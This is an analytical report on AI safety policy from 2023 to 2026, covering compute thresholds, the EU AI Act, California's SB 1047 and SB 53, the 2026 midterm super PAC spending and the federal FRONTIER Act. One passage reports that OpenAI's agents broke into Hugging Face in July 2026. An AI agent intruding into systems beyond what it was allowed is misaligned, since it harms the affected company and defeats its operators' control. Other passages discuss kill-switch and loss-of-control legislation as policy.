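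The threshold emerged from the final negotiations. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly because they did not want to burden European developers. The compromise put light duties on most general-purpose models and heavier ones on those with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can change the threshold. The legal basis for the rules was the EU's power to set common rules for its single market.

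The EU rule set its threshold at 10^25 operations of training computation, about a tenth of the threshold in the American order. On outside estimates, that included GPT-4, so the EU rule covered existing products, while the American threshold was meant for the next generation. The July paper's argument for thresholds applies to both, but by December negotiators also had Biden's order as an example, and a computation threshold had become an obvious compromise between regulating every model and regulating none. It is therefore hard to credit the EU threshold to any particular advocate, and it mattered more that the EU had a bill open for amendment.

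### Licensing, an international agency and a pause

Proposals to require approval for AI systems were several years old by 2023. *An FDA for Algorithms*, a 2017 article by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, proposed a federal agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until their makers had shown they were safe. In May 2023 Altman asked senators for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework that included licensing.

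Anderljung and colleagues wrote that a government could license the release of a model, as it does with a new drug, or also license its development, since someone might steal a model before release. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities and that applying it to the models that existed then could be excessive. They also worried that it might concentrate power in a few licensed companies.

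The proposal lacked a bill, an agency, a budget, a clear legal authority and an agreed definition of the models it covered. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* covers how existing American law might be used to track and license AI hardware and frontier models. Advocates would have needed to settle that question before asking a president to act alone. Even a finished bill would probably have failed, because control of Congress was split between the parties, many members feared slowing American companies down, and Senate leaders spent the autumn holding forums to learn about AI. Better preparation might still have led to hearings on an actual text, which would have been of some use to a later attempt.

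The suggested international agency was modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that efforts to build superintelligence might eventually need something similar, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said in June that he was open to the idea. In April, Muehlhauser had written that he had not yet seen a proposal for global regulation that he expected to be "both feasible and effective". He thought the United States should adopt a rule first and then persuade other countries to join, as it had with the chip controls.

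Here the lack of preparation was an obstacle, because the methods an AI inspector would need for checking what a company had trained on its chips existed only as research sketches. One, published by Yonadav Shavit in March 2023, would have required chips to keep records of the models they trained. Political reluctance mattered at least as much, and even thorough drafting in 2022 would not have produced an agency by the end of 2023. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it, even though he offered countries help with nuclear power in return for joining. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar bargain, with access to advanced chips as the reward for joining, and accepts that building such institutions "may take years or decades".

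The pause was the least developed of the three. The open letter called for every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. It did not specify how to measure "more powerful", and OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 used. It also did not specify which law a government could use or the conditions for resuming training. In April the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, published a list of policies for governments to work on during the pause, including audits and controls on computing power.

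The leading companies could have paused their own training without legal text, an agency or a budget, but they chose not to, so these gaps were not what stopped the pause. The companies said, or implied by their actions, that stopping alone would only let competitors catch up. A conditional pause was more successful. Shevlane and colleagues recommended pausing a training run if tests gave worrying results, and Anthropic's policy promised to do so. A company could accept that promise more easily because it would not have to pause unless a test went badly.

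### How prepared the participants thought they were

The people involved seldom claimed to have been ready. In April 2023, Muehlhauser recalled that about two years earlier he had struggled to identify any policy goals that would clearly improve the outcome. If one of the field's main funders struggled to name such goals in 2021, it is not surprising that nobody had drafted bills to achieve them by 2022. Part of the problem was that researchers did not yet know what to ask for, which lawyers could not have fixed.

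Anderljung and colleagues ended their paper by listing what remained to be done, including choosing a regulator, deciding whether it needed new powers, and fitting the scheme with other AI rules. They disagreed about how to define frontier AI. Governments also felt unready. Four days before the American order, Sunak asked in a speech how anyone could write laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and gave that as a reason to build the institute first.

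Later judgements by people in the companies are mixed. When Anthropic revised its scaling policy in October 2024, it admitted that it had not met every requirement of the first version exactly, and mentioned a set of tests finished three days late. Clark wrote in his newsletter in June 2024 that it was better to promote a couple of ideas that would be good in any future than to bet on ideas designed for one particular future. His 2021 proposal fits that advice, because the ability to test AI models is useful to a government whether the main danger turns out to be bias, cyberattacks or something nobody has listed. Testing was also the idea that Britain was able to adopt fastest.

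The table lists the adopted measures first and the rejected demands last. "Influence" means influence by people outside government or, for company policies, outside the company.

| Measure | Earliest statement traced | Readiness in January 2023 | Legal basis | Adopted form | Evidence of outside influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting above 10^26 operations | Monitoring of computing power, 2018–2021; the number, July 2023 | Idea, with no threshold or legal text | Defense Production Act | Compulsory reports to the Commerce Department | Strong for help with drafting; weak for the choice of number |
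| White House commitments | Outside testing and other checks, 2020 | Some companies tried parts of it; no shared text | None | Public promises by seven companies, later joined by others | Moderate; company staff had helped write the May paper |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Government monitoring, 2021 | Options memo, with no body or budget | Ministers' existing powers | Government testing team with voluntary access to models | Weak for the 2021 paper; moderate for the people hired |
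| Bletchley Declaration | General AI principles, 2019 | No draft | None | Non-binding statement by 28 countries and the EU | Moderate for vocabulary; weak for content |
| EU 10^25 threshold | Compute thresholds as an option, July 2023 | Bill under negotiation, with no threshold | EU single-market powers | Binding duties for models above the line | Weak |
| Company scaling policies | Tests for dangerous abilities, 2022 | Early tests, with no written policy | None | Promises to match safeguards to test results | Strong |
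| Federal licensing | Approval before sale, 2017 | Academic proposals | Would probably need Congress | Not adopted | |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | OpenAI's proposal, May 2023 | Idea, with no tested way to inspect | Would need a treaty | Not adopted | |
| Six-month pause | Open letter, March 2023 | No plan | None needed for a voluntary pause | Not adopted, except as a conditional promise | |

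## Rival coalitions competing for the same AI policy window

When governments turned their attention to AI in 2023, AI safety researchers were competing with at least four other coalitions, each with its own view of the problem and how to solve it. One of them mainly wanted governments to do less. These groups overlapped. Anthropic, for example, develops frontier models and also gives money to a campaign for stricter AI rules.

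### What each coalition wanted and what it had ready

AI safety groups worried about future models that could help someone kill thousands of people or that developers could not control. Congress passed drug safety and oil spill laws after disasters, but these groups argue that some AI disasters would be too large or permanent to learn from. In January 2023 they had early tests and research papers but no legal text. They also had contacts inside the leading companies and a few rich donors willing to pay for policy staff.

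Civil-rights and algorithmic-harm groups thought AI was already harming people. Employers, landlords, police and welfare offices were using software to make decisions about people, and some of those decisions were wrong. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a face recognition program wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. These groups could point to actual victims, and much of the conduct they complained about was already illegal, so agencies could act without waiting for Congress.

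They also had the most finished documents on AI itself, including the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. In 2019, members of Congress first introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make large companies assess the effects of their automated decisions. In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring software. In 2023, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wrote that nobody needed to draft AI policy from scratch.

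But the Blueprint was not binding, and Congress had not passed the bill. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff found that broad statements about AI ethics in American policy often failed to become specific measures. He suggests that the available measures may have looked unworkable or clashed with policymakers' values, and that agencies could act only within their own sectors. AI Now later focused more on the concentration of power in a few companies, and urged AI researchers to join movements for economic populism. This approach could attract many more supporters, but it probably makes Republican votes harder to get.

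Large developers mostly accepted that powerful models needed rules, and wanted those rules to be national and close to what they already did. They knew the technology best, and only they could run many of the tests that others were proposing. One national standard would also cost less to follow than 50 state ones. The developers disagreed on the details. In May 2023 Microsoft proposed licences for the most capable models, while Google told the government the next month that it preferred existing regulators to a new AI agency.

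The coalition for open models and start-ups saw heavy regulation as the main danger. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can run or alter it. Outsiders can inspect such a model, and small companies can build on it without asking permission, whereas licensing might leave the industry to the few firms that could afford the legal costs. The main weakness of this position is that a developer cannot recall published weights if the model turns out to be dangerous.

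This coalition had written few laws but would get most of what it wanted if every bill failed. Its most specific request was for exemptions. In July 2023, Hugging Face, GitHub and others asked EU negotiators to reduce the AI Act's burden on open-source developers. The final Act exempted open models from some requirements unless they posed systemic risk.

National-security advocates wanted to keep China from getting the chips needed to train advanced AI. Very few companies make these chips or the machines that produce them, so export controls can work without anyone defining a dangerous model. Critics reply that the controls cost American companies sales and give China a stronger reason to build its own industry. This coalition was the best prepared of the five. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and the commission's 2021 final report included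 draft legislation. The first broad chip controls were in force before ChatGPT came out, and the Commerce Department tightened them in October 2023 without needing a vote.

The safety and national-security coalitions overlapped, particularly at the RAND Corporation, which advised on Biden's executive order. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, RAND's president told an internal meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls" and the forthcoming order. He was talking to his own staff, so he may have overstated their influence. The two coalitions had a practical reason to cooperate, since export controls and compute thresholds both require the government to know who has large amounts of computing power.

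### How proposals reached Congress

The most prominent channel in 2023 was the AI Insight Forums, nine meetings that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held between September and December. The first brought together the heads of the largest technology companies, union leaders, civil-rights advocates and researchers. Later ones covered subjects such as jobs, elections, copyright, national security and the risk of catastrophe. Reporters could not attend. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported complaints that senators were seeking advice largely from executives who stood to profit.

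In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap based on the forums. It left most questions about regulation to the Senate's committees, but it endorsed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence, a figure taken from the National Security Commission's 2021 report. Civil-society groups that had taken part in the forums, including AI Now, responded with a "shadow report" complaining that the roadmap had neglected the harms they had described.

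Public hearings gave advocates a record to quote later, but the committees chose the witnesses, and each had only a few minutes to speak. A congressional fellow can work in an office for a year and comment on every draft. Think tanks can also supply text for officials to use. In 2026, more than 3,700 people applied for a fellowship to write AI safety proposals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

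An executive order set up classified government tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. One of the fellows' memos recommends that federally funded research centres do the testing. It names suitable centres, cites the contracting rule that would allow the work, and estimates a first-year cost of $30 million to $75 million. Few safety proposals were this specific in early 2023, but an official still has to read the memo and decide to use it.

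How advocates present information may matter less than they think. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) ran a field experiment with state legislators. Compared with a control group, expert information about AI policy increased legislators' engagement by 28 per cent and stories increased it by 34 per cent, a difference too small to favour either approach. Ethical and economic arguments worked equally well. But the researchers measured engagement by clicks on links and attendance at a webinar, which take much less commitment than sponsoring a bill.

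Companies also paid professional lobbyists. According to Lazzaro, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. OpenAI reported spending about $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, so they are a better measure of the companies' resources than of their effort on AI safety.

### The reports on donor-funded fellows

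In October 2023 *Politico* reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro recounts that the three senators leading on AI with Schumer each had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers, had one who came directly from OpenAI. Critics told *Politico* that the network was steering Congress's attention towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

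Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that *Politico* said Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the institute. One of Open Philanthropy's founders is married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight told the Washington Examiner that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

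Horizon says it is non-partisan, takes no view on policy and does not let funders choose fellows or their placements. RAND played down its part in the executive order when *Politico* investigated it that December. Supporters see the fellowships as a way to bring technical knowledge into government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment by a group that advises donors, says everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. This is good for Horizon's record as a training programme, but it also means the donors' influence could outlast the fellowship.

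The complaint about conflicts of interest is reasonable. Voters can look up who gave money to a senator's campaign, but most would not know that a foundation pays one of the people advising the senator on a bill. The claim that the fellows protected companies from regulation is weaker, because Blumenthal's licensing plan would have restricted the leading developers more than almost anything else before Congress. Nobody has compared the drafts from before and after the fellows arrived, so their effect on the legislation is unknown.

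News coverage also became part of the contest. Semafor reports that allies of the accelerationists, who want AI developed quickly and with few restrictions, publicised the safety network's connections to Democratic staff. Donors on the safety side paid for AI coverage at leading newsrooms.

### Research on who sets the agenda

The public, as well as insiders, may influence policymakers. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million public Twitter posts about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 by members of Congress. In weeks when public posting was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 22 per cent more, or roughly one and a half extra posts.

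For posts about ethics, the link was only 13 per cent and could have been due to chance. Yet ethics grew from almost none of Congress's posts on AI to about half of them in those three years, while the public's interest in it barely rose. Members probably heard about the subject from specialists and campaigners rather than the public, which would be a success for the civil-rights coalition.

The data are a poor guide to the years after ChatGPT because people who used the hashtag "#AI" in 2018 were mostly enthusiasts. Schiff also warns against treating the results as proof of causation. A focusing event, for instance, could have prompted both groups to post. Posting also takes much less commitment than voting.

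Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, argue that large technology firms now act within and across all of Kingdon's streams. In 2023, for example, company leaders warned the public about advanced AI, proposed ways to regulate it and lobbied policymakers. A follow-up paper calls such firms "super policy entrepreneurs", according to a feature by NUS, where two of the authors work. An oil company may do all of this on energy policy, but technology firms do it in many fields at once, and governments increasingly depend on their products.

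Large companies can act in all three of Kingdon's streams, which challenges his picture of the streams as separate. A company that helps to define the problem can define it to suit a solution it already has. But these companies do not always get the result they want. Taeihagh accepts that they are not a single bloc and that a public backlash can defeat them. They have also found it easier to stop a law than to get the national law they say they want.

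### California's SB 1047

The clearest contest between the coalitions took place in California. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on frontier models sponsored by three advocacy groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill addressed "critical harms", including mass casualties from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision.

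Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and protect employees who raised concerns. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. The bill also included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers.

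Wiener amended the bill several times, most heavily in August after Anthropic and others asked for changes.

| Subject | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs |
| Altered copies of a model | No minimum cost before the person altering it became responsible | Responsibility passed to anyone who spent over $10 million on further training |
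| Shutdown | Unclear whether it applied to copies held by others | Only copies the developer controlled |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | A board inside an existing agency |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent it |
| False statements | Perjury | No criminal penalty |
| Civil penalties | Available before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |

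The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Anthropic wrote in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Supporters argued that the companies had already promised to do most of what the bill required, and that a legal duty would stop them from dropping those promises under competitive pressure.

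OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set rules for frontier models. The prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li said the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models and discourage them from publishing weights. The amendments addressed part of this objection, but a company that published a model could still have faced a lawsuit if someone cheaply altered it and caused a disaster that reasonable care by the company would have prevented.

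The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that they applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on a new approach.

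Newsom's reasons fit poorly with those of the bill's main opponents. Covering smaller models would have put more start-ups and open-model developers under the law, which was what those opponents feared most. His point about how people use AI is closer to the civil-rights coalition's approach, and is a serious objection to relying on SB 1047 alone. But California could have regulated hiring software in another bill. Newsom also noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and their opposition may have influenced him more than he admitted in his message.

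SB 1047 was ready by almost any standard, with legal text, a threshold, a responsible body and majorities in both chambers. But the governor could still veto it, and the legislature had not overridden a veto in more than four decades. The drafting was useful later, because Wiener could work from the bill's text and the objections to it when he wrote the narrower SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025.

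### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

After SB 1047, both sides began spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's organisers copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent heavily for and against candidates in both parties in 2024. A rival network, Public First, formed in response. Both networks have separate committees for Democrats and Republicans.

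The totals in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published after the November election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
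| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Other counts are lower because they omit some spending. Citation Needed, a project that tracks campaign filings, lists $37.3 million for Leading the Future, but counts only independent expenditures, meaning money spent openly for or against a candidate. Each network also has a non-profit arm that can keep its donors secret. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First's non-profit in February 2026, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that Anthropic had given half of the $80 million the group had raised.

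The win rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. By late October, only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by *The Intercept* cited by HR NEWS. Both networks helped Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on him, and Public First ran ads praising his apparent opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws, as the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported. According to NDTV Profit, he ended up supporting state rules that Leading the Future's donors opposed.

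The two networks fought directly over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. His defeat may have discouraged other state legislators from writing similar laws, but it also helped Public First raise money. The group said it had raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to anger at spending against candidates who favoured regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

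The Arizona Capitol Times reports that a third group, Guardrails Alliance, began in June with backing from union members, AI safety researchers and progressives. In 2023 these people often argued over whether to worry about present or future harms. A common, well-funded opponent seems to have made cooperation easier.

In an Election Day exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. HR NEWS points out that they still did not rank AI among the issues that decided their votes, a problem climate change also had in 2009. But legislators who think voters dislike AI have less reason to fear attacks for regulating it. Wiener, who has already drafted two frontier AI bills, won a seat in the US House with Public First's support and will now be able to introduce one in Congress.

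### OpenAI's declaration and the competing bills

In an OpenAI statement on 9 September 2026, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that "The AI policy window is open, for now." *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. Lehane said the rules should cover a handful of leading laboratories and exempt start-ups and most open models.

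He also endorsed four California bills:

- SB 813, on approving independent organisations to assess AI risks
- AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors
- SB 1119, on protecting children who use companion chatbots
- AB 1864, on screening by companies that make synthetic DNA.

OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these, and Lehane said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. That may well be true, since the company had just released a model that it rated as critically dangerous for cyberattacks. But its agents had also broken into another company, Hugging Face, in July, and opposing safety bills two months later would have been awkward. Lehane would likely have made the same statement for either reason, so it isn't evidence of which mattered more.

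OpenAI risked fairly little by endorsing the bills. All four had already passed the legislature, so its support could affect only the governor's decision, though SB 1047 had been vetoed at that stage. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 because it wanted federal rules instead. By 2026 it was arguing that states should act first and that Congress could later adopt their common standards, a large change in position. Yet Lehane did not endorse any federal bill by name. Supporting a particular bill in Congress while opponents can still weaken it would be stronger evidence of the company's commitment.

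Lehane also used "window" differently from Kingdon, to mean the time left before AI outpaced the institutions meant to govern it. A window in Kingdon's sense can close much sooner, for instance when Congress adjourns. The House had one working week left before the midterms, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes several proposals competing for its attention.

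| Proposal | Stage in mid-September 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Introduced in July | Audits of developers; the commerce secretary could suspend development in an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Developers must be able to suspend or shut down advanced systems |
| Ban on superintelligence | Announced, not introduced | Permanent ban on developing or deploying it |
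| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced, not introduced | Federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |
| Revised Thune–Klobuchar bill | In drafting | Reportedly makes companies legally responsible for reducing their models' harms |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the ban. Its supporters can argue that an audit is useless if a system escapes control before anyone checks it. According to their summary, the ban would cover systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance", but a court would need to know on which tasks, since AI already beats people on some. The kill switch proposal is easier to explain and has sponsors from both parties. A kill switch works only if someone notices the danger in time and the company still controls every copy.

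The Frontier Act proposed the most elaborate administrative system. It would create a senior official for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers. That official would first have to find enough qualified assessors, and researchers had pointed out a shortage of them in 2023. Congress could pass both bills, and an auditor could check that a shutdown method works. But the bills need time from the same committees, and supporters of each may prefer to wait for their own version.

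None of them was likely to pass that week. President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI destroying the world as a "hoax", and the House speaker said Congress could not rush AI legislation. In November the Democrats won both chambers. The National Law Review expects this to bring more hearings and to make federal preemption of state laws much less likely. But most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. Democrats are also divided on licensing, liability and taxes on AI. Leading the Future can achieve much of its aim by helping to keep 41 senators opposed, while Public First needs its allies to agree on one bill and find Republicans who will vote for it.

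## What happened to the 2023 measures and which proposals were used again

The European Union's obligations for general-purpose models are the only AI measure from 2023 backed by statute, and they have changed the least. President Trump revoked the American executive order on his first day back in office. The British and American testing institutes have new names and narrower roles, and Anthropic has weakened the central promise of its scaling policy.

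| 2023 measure | Condition in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025, though several later bills reuse its compute threshold |
| US AI Safety Institute | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with no statute of its own |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Renamed the AI Security Institute, with no statute of its own |
| White House commitments | Still voluntary; six companies signed another voluntary agreement in 2026 |
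| Bletchley Declaration | Still non-binding; later summits gave safety less attention |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 |
| Company scaling policies | Weaker at Anthropic, but California now requires large developers to publish one |
| Licensing, an international agency, a pause | Not adopted |

### The repeal of Executive Order 14110

Trump signed the repeal on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed the order. Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform the previous summer, and it didn't require a vote in Congress.

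Biden's officials had also left the reporting scheme unfinished. The Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act to get some reports from developers in early 2024, and that September it proposed a permanent rule requiring them every quarter. It had not issued the final rule when Trump took office. A final rule would probably have lasted longer, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal and take public comments before completing it, although the new officials could have stopped enforcing the rule. The rule on cloud companies' foreign customers was also still a proposal.

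Some lesser-known parts of Biden's order survived because the new administration had a use for them. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to keep their chief AI officers, a post the order had created, and to keep extra checks on AI uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety.

### Why the testing institutes survived

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. It was part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and no law required it to exist, so it could have disappeared as easily as the order. Instead, in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it and told it to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. That September it published an evaluation that judged models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American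 ones, the kind of report that was clearly useful to an administration competing with China.

Britain had renamed its institute four months earlier. Ministers said it would focus on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had a much larger budget than its American counterpart and had already hired researchers whom the new government could redirect. Closing it would have meant losing people who were hard to recruit.

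Where the institutes had no statute to protect them, they therefore seem to have survived because they had staff and were useful, and to have kept only the work that the new governments wanted. People worried about AI-assisted weapons lost little from the change, but civil-rights groups lost a part of government that might have studied discrimination.

The American institute's position is still insecure. According to LawAI, a draft bill in June 2026 would have written the institute into law, moved it out of NIST and authorised $100 million a year for it. The summary of the July bill that followed includes no such provisions, and describes a new under secretary of commerce who would do the main regulatory work.

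### The EU's duties and the companies' promises

The EU's rules for developers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Most of the leading American companies signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

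The rest of the AI Act has been less stable. The National Law Review reported that in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had drafted those rules in 2021, long before anyone proposed the 10^25 threshold, but they were less ready to apply because companies needed detailed technical standards to comply with them, and the standards were late.

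According to Semafor, in February 2026 Anthropic limited its promise to pause training so that the promise no longer applies when the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Supporters of California's SB 1047 had predicted roughly this. Anthropic could change its policy on its own, whereas changing the EU's rules takes a vote of the member states and the Parliament.

### How clauses moved from bill to bill

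After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the expert group he appointed recommended more disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. State Senator Scott Wiener used the group's report in SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It does not set a minimum safety standard, so a company like Anthropic can still weaken its safety policy, but it has to publish and explain the change.

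New York's RAISE Act began as a separate bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it on California's model, though it kept a shorter, 72-hour reporting deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, it differs from the California and New York laws mainly in requiring independent audits.

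US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then drew on all three in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, released on 4 June 2026. The draft is 269 pages long and has titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours.

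Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier-model part into a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July, when the House referred it to two committees. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives June, probably through confusion with the draft.

The bill covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and larger companies have more duties. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI, both over three years. It must publish a framework, register with the government and hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed private organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six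 months.

| Provision | Earlier text | In the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Executive Order 14110, 2023; SB 53; RAISE | Same number |
| Published safety framework | Company policies, 2023; SB 53 | Nearly the same list of contents, in the same order |
| Catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | SB 53 | Nearly the same words |
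| Incident reports within 72 hours | SB 1047; RAISE | Same deadline and very similar wording |
| Yearly outside audit | SB 1047; SB 315 | Kept for large developers |
| Licensed private assessors | *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a 2019 paper by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield | Required for very large developers |

Some of the matches are too specific to be coincidences. Like SB 53, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes developers state which languages a new model supports and what kinds of output it produces, details that have little to do with catastrophes. Its 72-hour period begins when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, a phrase from SB 1047 and the version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed. The audit report must cover the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", which is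 also SB 1047's wording. So text from SB 1047, which never became law, reached Congress two years later, perhaps through another state.

The drafters also made substantive changes. In SB 53, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so the government would hear about such failures before they hurt anyone. The bill also bases companies' duties more on their spending than on their revenue. California reserves its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million a year, a threshold that could miss a laboratory that spends billions before it sells anything.

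The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This looks like a mistake, because Anderljung and colleagues had warned in 2023 that better algorithms would let dangerous models slip below a fixed threshold. Some of the bill's cross-references are also wrong, since they refer to lettered subsections but the definitions are numbered. Copied text still needs careful checking, though a committee would probably fix the numbering.

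The same provisions can fail for reasons unrelated to drafting. Utah's HB 286 included the 10^26 threshold, public safety plans and incident reports. A House committee in the Republican-controlled state approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in a primary and plans to bring it back.

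### Attempts to override state laws

Technology companies and many Republicans want federal preemption of state AI laws. The first major attempt would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years and offered no federal safety rules in exchange. The Senate removed it from a budget bill on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. House leaders tried to attach preemption to that year's defence bill and gave up in December.

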